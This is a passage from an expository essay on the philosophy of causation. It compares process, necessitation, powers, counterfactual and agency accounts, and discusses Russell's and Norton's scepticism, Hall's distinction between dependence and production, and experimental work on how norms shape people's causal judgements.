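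The conserved-quantity account works well for causes that make their effects less likely. Nearly all francium-223 nuclei decay into radium-223, which always turns into radon-219. A tiny fraction instead become astatine-219, of which only 3% turns into radon-219. When a radon nucleus comes from an astatine nucleus, the astatine nucleus is its cause, even though a radium nucleus would have been far more likely to produce radon. The account gives the right answer because the astatine nucleus passes its energy on to the radon nucleus.

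The barometer case is harder for a process account than it seems. The needle doesn't produce the storm, but as it moves it reflects light and stirs the air, so a little energy probably does pass from it to the place where the storm forms. Kistler replies to this sort of objection that we should look for the process that accounts for the property we want to explain, such as the storm's strength. That seems reasonable, but it brings back the question of what makes a difference to what, which the process account was supposed to avoid.

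Omissions are the hardest case for the account. The gardener passes nothing to the plant by not watering it, so Dowe denies that this omission causes the plant's death. He also denies that he caused a window across the road to stay intact by not throwing a rock through it. But he allows that absences can stand in a substitute relation, which he calls causation*. This could explain why we talk as if the gardener killed the plant, because watering it would have been a genuine causal process that kept it alive.

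A drawback of this account is that many ordinary causes turn out to involve absences. For example, biologists say that a molecule in some cells triggers a gene's activity, although it only stops another molecule from blocking the gene. Kistler also notes that general relativity has no generally valid law of energy conservation, so the account may hold only where space-time is nearly flat. Defenders can accept this limit because they aim to describe causation in the actual world, not every kind of causation we can imagine.

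### Necessitation and powers

According to David Armstrong, a causal law is a relation between universals, which are properties or types that many things can share. On his view, for example, being guillotined necessitates being decapitated, and a particular guillotining causes a particular decapitation because it is an instance of that law. This would explain why the two always go together, whereas a regularity account has to treat the pattern as a basic fact.

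Another version puts the necessity in things themselves, whose properties are powers that by their nature tend to produce certain effects. Stephen Mumford and Rani Lill Anjum add that a cause only tends towards its effect, rather than guaranteeing it, and that the tendencies of several causes combine like forces pulling in different directions. This suits causes that often fail to produce their effects. For example, the drug benfluorex causes fatal heart failure in only some of the people who take it. A believer in powers can say that it tends towards heart failure in the others too, but that other factors outweigh this tendency. Cartwright has also defended stable capacities, such as aspirin's capacity to relieve headaches.

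In the barometer case, low pressure has the power to lower the reading and to bring storms, while the reading has no power to bring storms. The account gets this case right, but only because we already know which powers things have. Absences have no powers, so on this account the gardener's failure doesn't cause the plant's death. Armstrong says that omissions are "not part of the real driving force in nature". On his view, the heat and dry air kill the plant, and the gardener fails to stop them.

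The main objection to Armstrong is that he hasn't explained why a relation between universals should make any difference to particular things. Calling the relation "necessitation" doesn't show that a guillotined person must lose his head. The problem for Mumford and Anjum is that causes don't always add up like forces. Two medicines might each be harmless but deadly together. They could reply that the combination has a power that neither medicine has, but this makes it harder to predict what a combination will do from the powers of its parts.

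Armstrong's defenders can reply that every account has to leave something unexplained. Armstrong thinks necessitation explains the regularities that Humeans accept without explanation, but he accepts necessitation itself without explanation. This is a fair reply to the demand for a further explanation, but it doesn't show that explanation should end with necessitation rather than with the regularities.

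### Hall's two concepts

The five accounts differ most over omissions.

| Account | Does the reading cause the storm? | Does the failure to water cause the plant's death? |
|---|---|---|
| Regularities and laws | Yes, unless we hold the pressure fixed | Yes |
| Counterfactual dependence | No | Yes |
| Intervention | No | Yes |
| Physical processes | No, if we count only relevant processes | No |
| Necessitation or powers | No | No |

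In *Two Concepts of Causation*, Hall argues that this disagreement arises because we use "cause" for two relations. One is dependence, in which the effect would not have happened without the cause. The other is production, in which the cause helps bring about the effect. The two usually occur together, as when a stone breaks a window, so we seldom notice the difference.

Suzy's throw produces the shattering of the bottle, but the shattering doesn't depend on her throw because Billy's stone would have broken the bottle anyway. Hall gives an example of dependence without production, in which Suzy flies a bomber towards its target while Billy escorts her in a fighter. Billy shoots down an enemy pilot who would otherwise have shot her down, and Suzy, unaware of this, bombs the target. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, but he doesn't help to produce it. He only stops something that would have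 prevented the bombing, which Hall calls double prevention.

Hall points out that three things we normally believe about causes fail in this case:

- **A chain of events connects a cause to its effect.** No such chain runs from Billy's shot to Suzy's bomb.
- **Whether one event causes another depends only on the process involved.** But if the enemy's base had been about to order him home, Suzy would have been safe anyway and the bombing would not have depended on Billy's shot. This is so even if everything that Billy and Suzy did was the same.
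- **If one thing causes a second, and that causes a third, the first causes the third.** The enemy pilot's alarm clock woke him in time to fly, so without it Billy would not have shot him down. If the shot caused the bombing, the alarm clock caused it too, which is absurd.

Hall holds that all three beliefs are true of production and false of dependence. Omissions can take part in dependence but not in production, so he can say that the plant's death depends on the gardener's failure to water it but wasn't produced by that failure.

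One objection is that having two concepts is extravagant if one would do. Hall replies that it is sensible to try a single concept first, just as it is sensible to look for lost keys first in the tidy half of a room, where the search is quick. But this is no reason to believe that one concept is enough. Another objection is that dependence isn't really causation. Hall concedes that production seems the more central idea, but thinks that dependence also matters to explanation and decision. Someone deciding whether to shoot down the enemy pilot would want to know whether the bombing depended on doing so.

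Hall's analysis of production is less secure than the distinction itself. He begins with simple cases that have no backups, such as Suzy throwing alone, and counts any process that closely matches one of them as production. Her throw therefore still produces the shattering when Billy throws too. Hall admits that he hasn't said how close the match must be. Lewis had tried a similar idea and given it up, partly because it wrongly counts the sergeant's order as a cause of the soldiers' advance. It does so because the order reaches them just as it would if the major were silent.

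De Vreese and Weber (2008), in *Conceptual Analysis of Causation*, describe Hall as probably the most influential of the philosophers who hold that we have several concepts of cause. Some conclude that the word "cause" doesn't refer to a single relation. Hall's distinction alone doesn't establish this because, as he acknowledges, he may have found two kinds of one thing. He borrows a comparison from Tim Maudlin: a mother may be the woman who supplied the egg, carried the pregnancy or raised the child, and it isn't obvious whether these are three concepts or three ways of being a mother.

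Kistler thinks that the two ideas are complementary. When Bob's cough wakes Carol, a physical process connects the cough to her waking, and coughing is also the sort of thing that makes a difference to whether people wake. He argues that an ordinary causal statement is true only if both conditions hold. This doesn't fit omissions, so he suggests that statements about them describe only how variables depend on one another. Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, argues that metaphors such as "connection" and "cement" have held back the study of causation. If he is right, these metaphors may partly explain why causation seems to require a physical link.

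### Where the accounts stand on realism

Causal realism holds that causation is mind-independent and that it is more than patterns of events. Regularity theorists accept the first claim and reject the second. They still have difficulty picking out the laws without relying on human standards.

Lewis's account is also Humean, but its claim to mind-independence is weaker than it looks. Whether the storm depends on the reading is determined by which possible worlds are closest to ours. Lewis admitted that closeness is vague, that this vagueness affects causation, and that in some contexts we use a different standard, on which a higher reading would have meant higher pressure. The choice of standard may depend on us, even though the answer does not once a standard is chosen. Some philosophers instead hold that what would have happened depends on powers or laws in the actual world, which would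 allow a non-Humean to accept a counterfactual account.

Some older theories define a cause as something a free agent could use to bring about its effect. Interventionism defines causes without reference to people, so it is compatible with causation being mind-independent. It is neutral on whether anything underlies the patterns of dependence it describes.

Process accounts fit mind-independence most easily, because energy passes from one thing to another whether or not anyone judges that it does. They are less clear about necessity. Kistler argues that the transfer of energy depends on laws. If those laws are only patterns across the whole universe, whether Suzy's stone broke the bottle depends partly on what happens elsewhere, and process accounts become less appealing as theories of local connections.

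Armstrong thinks that causation is more than a pattern and that causes necessitate their effects. Mumford and Anjum accept the first claim but deny the second. They think a cause necessitates only a tendency towards its effect, so a struck match necessarily tends to light even if it stays unlit.

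## Whether causation exists independently of those who judge it

The accounts of causation compared so far all assume that there is something to describe. In 1913 the British philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that there isn't. In an essay later included in *Mysticism and Logic and Other Essays*, he called the law of causality "a relic of a bygone age" that, like the monarchy, survived only because people wrongly thought it harmless.

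### Two arguments against causes

Russell attacked the principle that the same cause always has the same effect. One of his arguments concerns what kind of event a cause could be:

1. If the principle is true, then whenever an event of the cause's kind occurs, an event of the effect's kind follows.
2. If we describe the cause loosely, as "putting a penny in a ticket machine", something can always intervene. An earthquake may wreck the machine before the ticket comes out.
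3. If we describe the cause so fully that nothing could intervene, we have to include its whole surroundings, which will almost certainly never recur.
4. So the principle is either false or has practically no instances.

The other argument concerns physics. Jovanović and Lazarević reconstruct it from remarks in different parts of the essay, roughly as follows:

1. Advanced science is our best guide to what exists.
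2. The laws of advanced science, such as the law of gravitation, are equations that relate the state of a system at one moment to its state at others. They don't mention causes.
3. These equations fix earlier states from later ones just as they fix later states from earlier ones, whereas causation runs only one way.
4. So the word "cause" doesn't refer to anything real.

A ball in flight illustrates the third step. Suppose it is 20 metres up and rising at 10 metres per second, and gravity changes its speed by 10 metres per second every second. Its height t seconds from now is 20 + 10t − 5t². Setting t to 1 gives a height of 25 metres one second from now, and setting t to −1 gives 5 metres one second ago. The same formula gives both heights, yet nobody thinks the ball's present motion caused its earlier height. Kistler uses falling bodies to make the same point, and concludes that a law and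 a starting state are not enough for causation.

Russell thought that the only reason causation seems to run one way is that we describe causes and effects in different amounts of detail. Many things can cause a man's death, so the cause seems to fix the effect but not the other way round, but "he died" is a very vague description. If we instead take the cause to be drinking arsenic and the effect to be the whole state of the world five minutes later, one cause can have many effects.

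Russell allowed us to call one event the cause of another if events of the first kind have regularly been followed by events of the second, as long as we mean only that the later event is probable when the earlier one occurs. In this sense night causes day, and striking a match causes it to light even though damp matches don't light. He thought such rules were useful in daily life and in young sciences, which replace them with equations as they mature.

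### Replies to the two arguments

The argument about recurrence works only against the idea that a cause guarantees its effect. Jovanović and Lazarević point out that Lewis's account starts instead from the idea that the effect would not have happened without the cause. This can be true of a particular stone breaking a particular window even if nothing exactly like it ever happens again.

The argument from physics is missing a premise. Modest causal realists can accept that causes don't appear in the basic laws, because they think causation is real in the way that temperature is. To rule out their view, Russell would need to add that there are no causes at any level unless there are causes at the most basic one. The philosopher Alyssa Ney attributes this premise to him, and Jovanović and Lazarević reject it. They seem right that it needs an argument, since the same premise about temperature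 would be false.

Some critics also dispute what Russell said about physics. Physicists use the word "cause" fairly often in their journals, and some processes involving the weak nuclear force distinguish past from future. But it is hard to see how those processes could explain why a window breaks after a stone hits it. The more promising reply is to accept that the laws are symmetrical in time and look elsewhere for the direction of causation.

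### Causation as folk science

Norton (2003), in *Causation as Folk Science*, defends a version of Russell's view. His target is the idea that nature is governed by cause and effect, and that each science finds the particular forms that causation takes in its own subject. He asks whether this idea restricts what a science can say:

- **If it does**, it will probably turn out to be false. Newton thought it absurd that one body could act on another across empty space, but nineteenth-century physicists came to accept that gravity did so. Others thought that causes must determine their effects, but in standard quantum theory even a complete description of a radium-221 atom gives only a 50% chance that it will decay in the next 30 seconds.
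- **If it doesn't**, calling something a cause adds nothing to the science. Energy is different, because every science can measure it on the same scale and study its conversion from one form to another.

Norton also argues that even Newton's mechanics allows events without causes. He imagines a small mass at rest on top of a frictionless dome, whose surface lies (2/3g)r^(3/2) below the top at a distance r along the surface, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a mass of one unit, the outward force is then √r, so Newton's second law says that the acceleration of r is √r. One solution is that the mass stays at the top forever. Another is that it stays there until some time T and then slides off, with

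r = (t − T)⁴ / 144

The acceleration in this second solution is (t − T)²/12, which equals √r, so it obeys the law. T can be any time, and the mass can slide in any direction. The theory assigns no probabilities to the possible times.

One way to see how a mass could start moving for no reason is to imagine the process in reverse. Someone at the rim of the dome pushes the mass towards the top, just hard enough for it to stop there. Newton's laws allow any such motion to run backwards, so they also allow a mass to sit at the top and then slide off. This depends on the shape of the dome. On a hemisphere, the mass would take forever to reach the top, so reversing its motion would not give a mass that starts from rest.

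Matter consists of atoms, so no real surface has exactly this shape, and the example shows only what Newton's theory permits. It also counts only against the principle that every event has a cause, which someone can reject while still believing that smoking causes cancer.

Norton thinks that in suitable conditions the world behaves as if there were causes. Einstein's general relativity treats gravity as the curvature of space-time, but in our solar system things behave almost exactly as if gravity were a force. Heat likewise behaves like a fluid called caloric as long as none of it turns into work. Norton thinks that causes are as real as caloric and gravitational force, and doesn't regard them as fictions. This is less sceptical than the phrase "folk science" suggests, because engineers still use gravitational force to plan the paths of spacecraft.

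### Effective strategies

Cartwright (1979), in *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*, agrees with Russell that causal laws can't be derived from the equations of physics or from statistics. But she denies that we can do without them, because we need them to tell effective strategies from ineffective ones. TIAA, which insures college teachers, wrote to her that its customers live longer on average than those of commercial insurers, but that buying one of its policies would not make her live longer. French canal builders in Central America found that spraying oil on swamps stopped malaria from spreading and that burying contaminated blankets did not.

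She argues that which strategies work is an objective fact, and that laws about which things occur together don't settle it. Owning a policy is associated with a longer life, but she claims that only a causal law distinguishes buying one, which doesn't lengthen life, from giving up smoking, which does.

The records of the three lamps fit both the chain A → B → C and the common cause A ← B → C, so we can't tell from the statistics which is right. But forcing A on helps to light C only if the chain is right. Cartwright accepts the general conclusion that two worlds could share all their statistical laws but have different causal laws.

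Russell could reply that, given the exact state of everything, the equations of physics would determine how long Cartwright will live if she buys the policy. But "if she buys the policy" doesn't pick out one state of everything. We need to decide what else to keep the same, such as her health and her job, and this seems to require knowing which things buying a policy would change. So Cartwright makes a convincing case that we need causal knowledge to choose well. Causal laws may still not be a basic part of the world, because they might depend on physical facts more complicated than statistical associations.

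The philosopher Mathias Frisch argues that physicists also need causal assumptions. When telescopes in different places record matching patterns of light, astronomers infer that a star produced them all. The equations for light would let them calculate where it came from only if they knew the state of light over a vast region, but they have just a few measurements. Frisch says they fill the gap by assuming that separate rays would not match unless they had a common cause. A critic could say they are instead assuming that separate rays were unrelated when the universe began, which is a statistical assumption that doesn't mention causes.

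### The direction of causation

In *The Time-Asymmetry of Causation*, Price and Weslake ask why causes typically come before their effects. One answer, in line with Hume's definitions, is that "cause" is just our name for the earlier event, but this doesn't explain why we can plan for next week and not for last week.

The philosophers David Albert and Barry Loewer look for an explanation in the early universe. Entropy is, roughly, a measure of how many arrangements of particles would look the same on a large scale. Lukewarm water has higher entropy than ice floating in hot water because its molecules can be arranged in far more ways.

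If we find a half-melted ice cube in a glass and treat every arrangement of molecules that would look like this as equally likely, the laws of physics correctly imply that the ice will almost certainly go on melting. But because the laws are symmetrical in time, they also imply, wrongly, that the ice was almost certainly more melted a few minutes ago. Albert corrects this by adding the assumption that the universe began with very low entropy.

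This assumption also helps explain why we have records of the past and not of the future. Footprints are evidence that somebody walked by only if the sand was smooth beforehand. Records in general depend on the low-entropy beginning in the same way.

Loewer extends the idea to decisions. Suppose two versions of the present differ only in whether Ann decides to drop ice into her drink. Both must have developed from the same low-entropy beginning and fit the same records, so their pasts will almost certainly look the same. No such condition applies to their futures, which can differ a great deal. Her decision therefore makes a difference to what comes later but hardly any to what came earlier.

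Lewis's account may also need added conditions about entropy. He hoped that his way of ranking possible worlds would explain why later events depend on earlier ones and not the reverse, but Jovanović and Lazarević cite an argument by Adam Elga that it does so only with such conditions.

The entropy account still depends partly on the observer. If the laws are deterministic, a different decision requires a slightly different past, all the way back to the beginning of the universe. Albert and Loewer can say only that these differences are too small and scattered for anyone to notice or use, and what counts as too small depends on the scale at which creatures like us see and act. Loewer's explanation also starts from a decision, which requires someone to make it.

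### Causation from an agent's point of view

According to the agency theory that Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed in 1993, one event causes another if bringing about the first would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about the second. The theory correctly implies that a low barometer reading does not cause a storm, because it uses the probabilities of someone who is deciding what to do. A storm is equally likely whether that person pins the needle at "low" or "high".

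Defenders of the agency theory have compared causation to colour. On one common view, an object is red if it would look red to normal people in normal light. It doesn't follow that sunsets had no colour before anything could see. As Price (2014) explains in *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, we apply our actual standards to the times and places we imagine, even if nobody is there. Similarly, the agency theory doesn't imply that the moon had no effect on the tides before there were agents.

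Earthquakes are a problem for the agency theory of causation because nobody can bring one about by moving continental plates. Menzies and Price reply that the plates resemble things people can manipulate, so we can extend the idea of a cause to them by analogy. But a block of rock that slips in a laboratory press differs from a continental plate in size, depth and shape. It is a good model only if it resembles the plate in the respects that cause shaking, and it is hard to identify those without already knowing something about what causes earthquakes.

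The theory also looks circular, because bringing something about is causing it. Menzies and Price compare learning what it is to bring something about with learning the word "red" from samples. Children don't need a definition, because from a very young age they do one thing and thereby achieve another.

Price now prefers a different reply, which is to explain why creatures like us came to think in causal terms rather than to define causation. Our ancestors had to be agents before they could think causally, but they didn't have to think of themselves as agents, so they didn't need the concept of a cause beforehand. This avoids the circle but sets aside the question of what causation is. Price admits that some people will think he is ignoring a pressing question.

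### Is the direction of causation like left and right?

In *Causal Perspectivalism* (2005), Price argues that causal concepts depend on the user's situation. He compares them to "left" and "right", "near" and "far", and "foreigner". People on both sides of a border mean the same thing by "foreigner", but each side applies the word to the other. Foreigners are real, and we can count them and be mistaken about where they live, but we still learn something when we discover that they call us foreigners too.

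In Price's view, the situation that matters for causation is someone making a decision. The decision-maker has to treat some things as settled, because she knows them or could find them out before she acts, and other things as up to her. She can't treat the same thing as both. For us, what we could already know is mostly in the past, so we treat the past as settled and the future as open.

Price imagines agents in a part of the universe where entropy increases in the opposite direction. They would remember what we call the future and plan for what we call the past, so what we call the effect would be the cause for them. Price thinks that neither they nor we would be wrong. He also takes an example from Woodward, in which a patient dies for lack of antibiotics. We don't usually say that a stranger in a distant city caused the death by not bringing some, because we don't treat a visit by the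 stranger as a serious possibility, though someone else might.

The philosopher Jenann Ismael has argued that we can explain our sense of control over the future by the physics that gives us records of the past and the fact that we are part of the world we are predicting. Price replies in *The practical arrow*, published online in 2025, that this isn't enough. Suppose that only people who grew up in Berlin choose a certain kind of doughnut. Someone who watches a woman choose it can infer that she had a Berlin childhood, but it would be silly for her to choose it in order to have had one. The connection between her choice and her childhood is the same for the observer as for her. Price concludes that we can't explain why she has no control over the past without mentioning her own direction in time as an agent.

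In *Deliberative Approach to Causation*, Fernandes explains the same asymmetry differently. Tamsin's taking an umbrella causes her to stay dry if her deciding to take it in order to stay dry is good reason to believe that she will. When people deliberate properly, their decisions can't be evidence for past outcomes that they want, so they can't control the past. On this account, causal relations match the evidence people need to make decisions, but whether something is good evidence need not depend on their opinions.

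Price's case of the reversed agents doesn't clearly show that the direction of causation depends on the agent. The agents live where entropy increases in the opposite direction in time, so the direction of causation could depend on their surroundings instead. Similarly, down in Australia is nearly the opposite of down in Britain, but gravity determines which way is down, whoever is looking.

To separate the two possibilities, we would need an agent who remembers and plans in the opposite direction to everything around it. Such an agent may be physically impossible, because remembering and planning seem to depend on increasing entropy. Price discusses a similar case, in which intelligent trees see apples jump from the ground onto branches, and suggests that the trees could be watching a virtual world. But then it is doubtful whether they could act on that world, and his view concerns creatures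 that act.

### Minimal realism

Woodward agrees that we have the concept of a cause because we are agents. We noticed that changing some things changes others, and we needed to distinguish these cases from mere correlations. But he argues that causal relations don't depend on us. If moving a barometer's needle doesn't affect storms, that is true whatever we believe, want or can do. He says that thinking otherwise means supposing that our interest in changing something could magically create a connection between it and something else.

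This view is a minimal form of realism because it doesn't require powers, necessary connections or any other explanation of the facts about interventions. It allows our interests to influence which causal questions we ask and, as in the case of the stranger and the antibiotics, which possibilities we take seriously.

Price replies that Woodward's account still refers to us. If our idea of a cause comes from what we can change, creatures in a different situation would form the idea in the same way but apply it differently. Woodward could answer that this shows only where the idea came from. For example, only creatures that open bottles need the concept of a corkscrew, but whether a tool will pull a cork doesn't depend on them. Ismael (2016), in *How do causes depend on us?*, similarly distinguishes several ways a concept can depend on its users.

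DeWitt has recently defended what he calls pragmatist realism, a position close to Woodward's. On this view, we identify causes through human concerns and practices, but the causal relation itself doesn't depend on any agent's perspective. He argues that Price's case for perspectivalism rests on an unacceptable premise, and that Ismael's view is compatible with this kind of realism.

In his more recent book *Causation with a Human Face*, Woodward asks what purposes causal thinking serves, which he distinguishes from asking what causation "is". In *Review of James Woodward's Causation with a Human Face*, Andersen (2022) objects that the two questions can't be so separate, because no account of what causation is could differ very much from our concept of it. If she is right, we can also learn something about causation by studying why agents need the concept, though it doesn't follow that causation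 depends on agents.

### Facts and the meaning of "real"

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Physicists and philosophers can work out whether the universe's low-entropy beginning explains why we have records only of the past, and whether astronomers could replace their causal assumptions with statistical ones. Whether any agent could remember and plan in the opposite time direction to its surroundings depends on what memory and planning physically require.

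Other disagreements are about what it takes to be real. Russell expected causes to appear in the laws of advanced science. Jovanović and Lazarević require only that causal relations depend on things that appear in those laws, and not on our minds. They deny that this disagreement is merely verbal, because their definition still excludes any view on which causal relations depend on human thought, language or interests.

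Price's view is hard to classify by this definition. He agrees that the moon raised tides before anyone existed, and he thinks people can be wrong about causes. But he holds that reversed agents could correctly say that the tides affect the moon's earlier position, whereas a realist about the direction of causation would say they had cause and effect the wrong way round. Price and the realist could accept the same equations, history of the universe and predictions about what each agent would see, so no observation of the tides would show which of them is right.

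## What experiments on people can show about causation itself

Experiments on people might also bear on whether causation is mind-independent. Someone could use them to argue against realism as follows:

1. People's causal judgements vary with social norms, with how often things happen and with visual details, such as how other objects in a display are moving.
2. Judgements that tracked a mind-independent relation would not vary in these ways.
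3. So people's causal judgements do not track a mind-independent relation.

This is a debunking argument, an attempt to discredit a belief by explaining how people come to hold it. Its conclusion is about people's judgements, so causal relations could exist even if the argument succeeds, just as fog makes people misjudge distances without changing them. To reject realism, a sceptic would have to add that we have no reason to believe in causal relations apart from these judgements.

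Some of the variation is also no sign of error. If people are estimating causal power, their ratings should change with how often the effect occurs without the cause. Even when people do misjudge causes, their mistakes are no reason to doubt that causation is real, just as a stick that looks bent in water is no reason to doubt that sticks have shapes. The influence of norms is harder to explain, because whether a professor is allowed to take a pen seems irrelevant to what happens when he does.

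### Causal structure and "the cause"

In *Causal selection and egalitarianism*, Bebb and Beebee discuss a thought experiment in which scientists on Venus, where lightning is supposedly common and oxygen rare, watch through a telescope as lightning starts a forest fire on Earth. Forest rangers would presumably say that the lightning caused the fire, while the Venusians would say that the oxygen did. Yet both groups could agree that there would have been no fire if either had been absent.

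The rangers and the Venusians therefore agree about the causal structure and differ only over which factor to call the cause. Likewise, if professors had been allowed to take pens and assistants had not, people would probably have picked the assistant as the cause, but the receptionist would still have run out of pens. So judgements can vary with norms and still track a mind-independent structure, because the question "what was the cause?" is partly about what is normal.

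Some philosophers go further and say that "caused" always involves a comparison. Suppose 20 milligrams of a poison is enough to kill and an assassin uses 25. A court will say that the dose caused the death, but the assassin may say that the victim would have died with less. On this view, giving 25 milligrams rather than none caused the death, but giving 25 rather than 20 did not. Both claims are true whoever is speaking. However, as Bebb and Beebee point out, this view can't explain the judgements about the pens, since the alternative for both people was to leave the pen alone.

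This defence of realism works for causal structure, but it may not work for what ordinary people mean by "cause". If everyday causal statements assign responsibility, as *Following the FAD* suggests, they really do depend on norms. Bebb and Beebee describe two ways to resist this conclusion. People may be mistaken when they deny that the assistant caused the problem, or they may accept that the assistant's act was a cause but think it would be unhelpful to say so. Most experiments can't distinguish these possibilities, because participants only rate their agreement with a sentence such as "Professor Smith caused the problem".

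Realists could concede this argument and use "cause" for the structure alone, as physicists use "work" in a sense of their own. Realists would then have to stop treating ordinary people's choice of "the cause" as evidence about that structure.

### Blame and purposes in nature

Rose's *Folk Intuitions of Actual Causation* makes a debunking argument of this more limited kind, aimed at philosophers who test their theories of causation against ordinary judgements. Rose compares such a philosopher to a man who puts lipstick on his forehead for a headache because a doctor recommended it. Once the man learns that the doctor relied on astrology, he no longer has a good reason to believe in the treatment.

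Rose argues that two unreliable processes affect ordinary causal judgements, one of which is the desire to blame. In an experiment by the psychologist Mark Alicke, people rated a speeding driver as more of a cause of an accident if he was hurrying home to hide cocaine than to hide an anniversary present. Rose asks whether anyone would advise jurors to consult their desire to blame when deciding what a defendant caused.

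The other process is a tendency to see purposes in nature. Rose told 211 people about a rare bird that depends on a nutrient made by a rock when the sun warms it. A branch falls and shades the rock, but chemicals inside it move down and take heat from the ground. In one version the birds survive. In the other, the heat sets off a violent reaction and they die. Participants rated from 1 to 6 whether the rock caused the outcome, and whether they agreed with statements such as "I believe the Earth is alive". These were the mean causal ratings:

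| | Birds survived | Birds died |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger belief in a living Earth | 4.87 | 3.47 |
| Weaker belief | 4.09 | 2.56 |

A program that searches for the best-fitting causal graph drew an arrow from these beliefs to the causal ratings, and Rose concludes that the beliefs influence causal judgement. But Rose measured the beliefs without changing them, so a confounder could have produced the link. For example, both questions used the same agreement scale, so people who tend to agree with statements would score high on both.

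People don't need to believe in purposes to rate the two outcomes differently, either. If the chemicals had stayed where they were, the birds would have died for lack of the nutrient. So only their survival depended on what happened in the rock, and the ratings differ as the but-for test predicts.

Rose's argument also gives little support to an opponent of realism, because calling the influence of blame an error assumes there is a fact about what the driver caused that doesn't depend on how much anyone blames him. Rose accepts this, and argues that we must know what someone caused before we can hold them morally responsible for it.

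*Why Your Causal Intuitions are Corrupt* challenges ordinary judgements without appealing to where they come from. It argues that no coherent theory can agree with typical judgements both about pre-emption and about cases where one event creates a threat and also removes it, as when a falling rock endangers a hiker but also makes him duck. If that is right, some of these judgements are false whatever causation is. That would be a good reason not to require a theory to fit them all, but not a reason to think there are no facts about causation.

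### When norms make no difference

Norms don't seem to affect all causal judgements. In *Demoralizing causation*, Danks, Rose and Machery gave 63 students two stories. In one, a doctor wants to know whether a plant causes rashes. In the other, a man who hates his neighbour injects a stolen liquid into the hoses that water the neighbour's orchids, hoping to prevent a cure for cancer. The liquid might be poison, fertiliser or water. After each story the students saw 48 cases, one at a time, and rated how strongly the plant or the liquid caused the effect.

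The ratings followed the frequencies, and the researchers found no difference between the stories. A second experiment with 48 people gave the same result. But other participants, who saw no cases and only read that "most", "few" or "about half" of the plants had died or people had rashes, gave higher ratings for the story with the villain. Norms may therefore influence only judgements about situations that people read about, and nearly all the experiments on norms have used such situations.

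This is fairly good evidence, though the experiments had only an 80% and a 68% chance of detecting a small effect. The stories also differed in more than morality, because the villain took his liquid from a bottle labelled "poison". The label gave readers a reason to expect dead plants, and those who saw no cases had little other information.

### The argument from success

People also get a great deal right about causes. They cook food, cure infections and build bridges by acting on causal beliefs, and they usually get roughly what they intended. One argument for causal realism is that this success would be an extraordinary coincidence if no relations in the world matched those beliefs, so there are causal relations that hold whatever anyone thinks. Manola and Psillos (2023), in *Causation, from a human point of view*, point out that Woodward's work relies on a similar claim, that causal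 reasoning could not succeed unless certain relations existed in nature.

Hall (2024), in a review of *Causation with a Human Face*, imagines a community whose concept of a cause doesn't distinguish causation from correlation due to a common cause. These people would try to prevent storms by stopping a barometer's needle from falling. They could define "cause" however they liked, but they would be bad at controlling what happens around them. This makes it hard to believe that the distinction exists only in our minds.

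However, success doesn't guarantee that a particular causal belief is true. A doctor can cure patients with a useless drug if the patients expect it to work. The argument also doesn't refute perspectivalism, because Price's reversed agents would succeed in their own surroundings while disagreeing with us about which events are causes and which are effects.

Our success at causal judgement is also no evidence for the non-Humean claim that causes have powers or necessitate their effects. If the world contains only stable patterns, including patterns in what follows when someone intervenes, antibiotics will still cure infections and moving a barometer's needle will still have no effect on storms. Adding powers changes none of these predictions, so our success is equally likely with or without them. Non-Humeans can still argue that necessity explains the patterns, but experiments on causal judgement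 give us no reason to accept or reject that argument.

### What if learners have to assume that powers exist?

Cheng theorizes that people interpret frequencies by assuming that causes have unobservable powers. In *Humans' Invariance Assumption* she adds that learners must assume that a cause works the same way in different circumstances. Knowledge of a cause would be useless if the cause had changed by the time we used that knowledge.

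Suppose a medicine raises the proportion of people with headaches from 0% to 50% in one town and from 50% to 100% in another. ΔP is 0.5 in both towns, but if the medicine had the same causal power in both, it would raise the proportion in the second town only to 75%. The 100% result suggests that something in the second town makes the medicine more harmful. Cheng thinks learners should respond to such a surprise by looking for the missing factor and revising their idea of the cause. In a reply to her, Woodward reports that Cheng and Mimi Liljeholm found that ordinary people reason this way.

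If learners need this assumption to interpret frequencies, they can't have learned it from the frequencies alone. This counts against the idea that people get their concept of a cause only by noticing that one thing regularly follows another. But needing the assumption doesn't make it true, because a false assumption can still be useful. For example, a chess player does well to assume that her opponent will find the best reply, even if the opponent often misses it.

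A power can also be Humean even if nobody can observe it. We can't see the rays' power because we can't tell which of the exposed dishes would have mutated anyway. A Humean can accept this and treat the power as a fact about how often mutations would follow exposure if nothing else caused them, a fact that depends on the overall pattern of events.

### Judging causal thinking by what it is for

In *Causation with a Human Face* (2021), Woodward instead uses these experiments to judge ways of thinking about causes by how well they serve our purposes. One of the most important, he writes in *Introduction to Causation With A Human Face*, is discovering relations that we can use to change things. Someone who concludes that a medicine works when patients recover equally often with and without it will waste money on it, so this is a bad way to reason. By contrast, Cheng's theory showed that some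 patterns in people's ratings made sense, though psychologists had dismissed them as irrational.

On this approach, we use experiments to find out how people reason, then ask whether reasoning that way helps them. Woodward gives philosophers' intuitions a modest role. He thinks a philosopher's judgement that Suzy's stone broke the bottle is useful as a prediction that other people will judge the same, which an experiment can test.

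One of Woodward's standards is invariance, the extent to which a causal relation continues to hold when circumstances change. Knobe, in *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions*, imagines a woman, Samantha, who has genes for dark skin and lives in a society that denies dark-skinned people an education. In his example, these genes lower the chance of being able to read from 90% to 5% in the racist society but make no difference in one without racism. Changing Samantha's genes would have changed whether she learned to read, so they are a cause by the interventionist test. But most people would be reluctant to say that her genes caused her illiteracy. Woodward explains this by saying that the relation is not very invariant, because it would disappear if the racism did.

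Knobe points out that people think of a society without racism even if they consider it very unlikely, because they think it would be good. So their values affect their causal judgements. Woodward agrees, but says that values influence only which changes we consider. Whether the link between the genes and illiteracy would survive the end of racism is an objective matter. This is another way in which norms can affect causal judgements without affecting what those judgements are about.

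Invariance matters partly because of human limitations. Woodward imagines Larry, who knows every law and the exact state of everything. Larry could calculate what would happen in each case, so he wouldn't need to know which relations were invariant. People, who can't do this, start with rules that work in a few situations and look for ones that work in more.

### Choosing the right level of detail

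Woodward's other main standard is proportionality, an idea from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. In *Proportionality* (2021), Woodward says that a causal claim should not describe any dependence that doesn't exist, and should leave out as little as possible of what the effect does depend on. For example, a pigeon named Sophie has learned to peck only at red targets, and she pecks at a scarlet one. It seems better to say that she pecked because the target was red than because it was scarlet, since she would have pecked at crimson too. It would be wrong to say that she pecked because it was coloured, since she would have ignored a blue one.

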